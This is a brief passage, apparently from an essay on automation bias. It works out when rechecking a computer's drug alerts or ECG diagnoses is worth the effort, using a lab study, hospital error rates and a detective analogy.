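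The objection is strongest in laboratories, where *L* is close to zero for the participants because withholding a simulated drug harms no one. Suppose a student believed that 95% of the alerts were right and that reading the drug entry would catch half of the mistakes. Checking would then be worthwhile only if an error mattered to her more than 40 times as much as the effort of looking up the drug. An error would clearly matter that much if a real patient needed the drug to prevent blood clots.

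This defence is weaker for the hospital records. At the 19% error rate in Bogun's study, if rereading a tracing catches half of the computer's mistakes, it is worthwhile whenever the harm from a wrong diagnosis is more than about 11 times the burden of rereading. The harm from a needless course of anti-clotting drugs is far greater than that. But skipping the check can still suit the doctor, who saves time while the patient takes the drugs, even though it does more harm than good overall. The same is true of a detective who arrests someone on an unchecked match.
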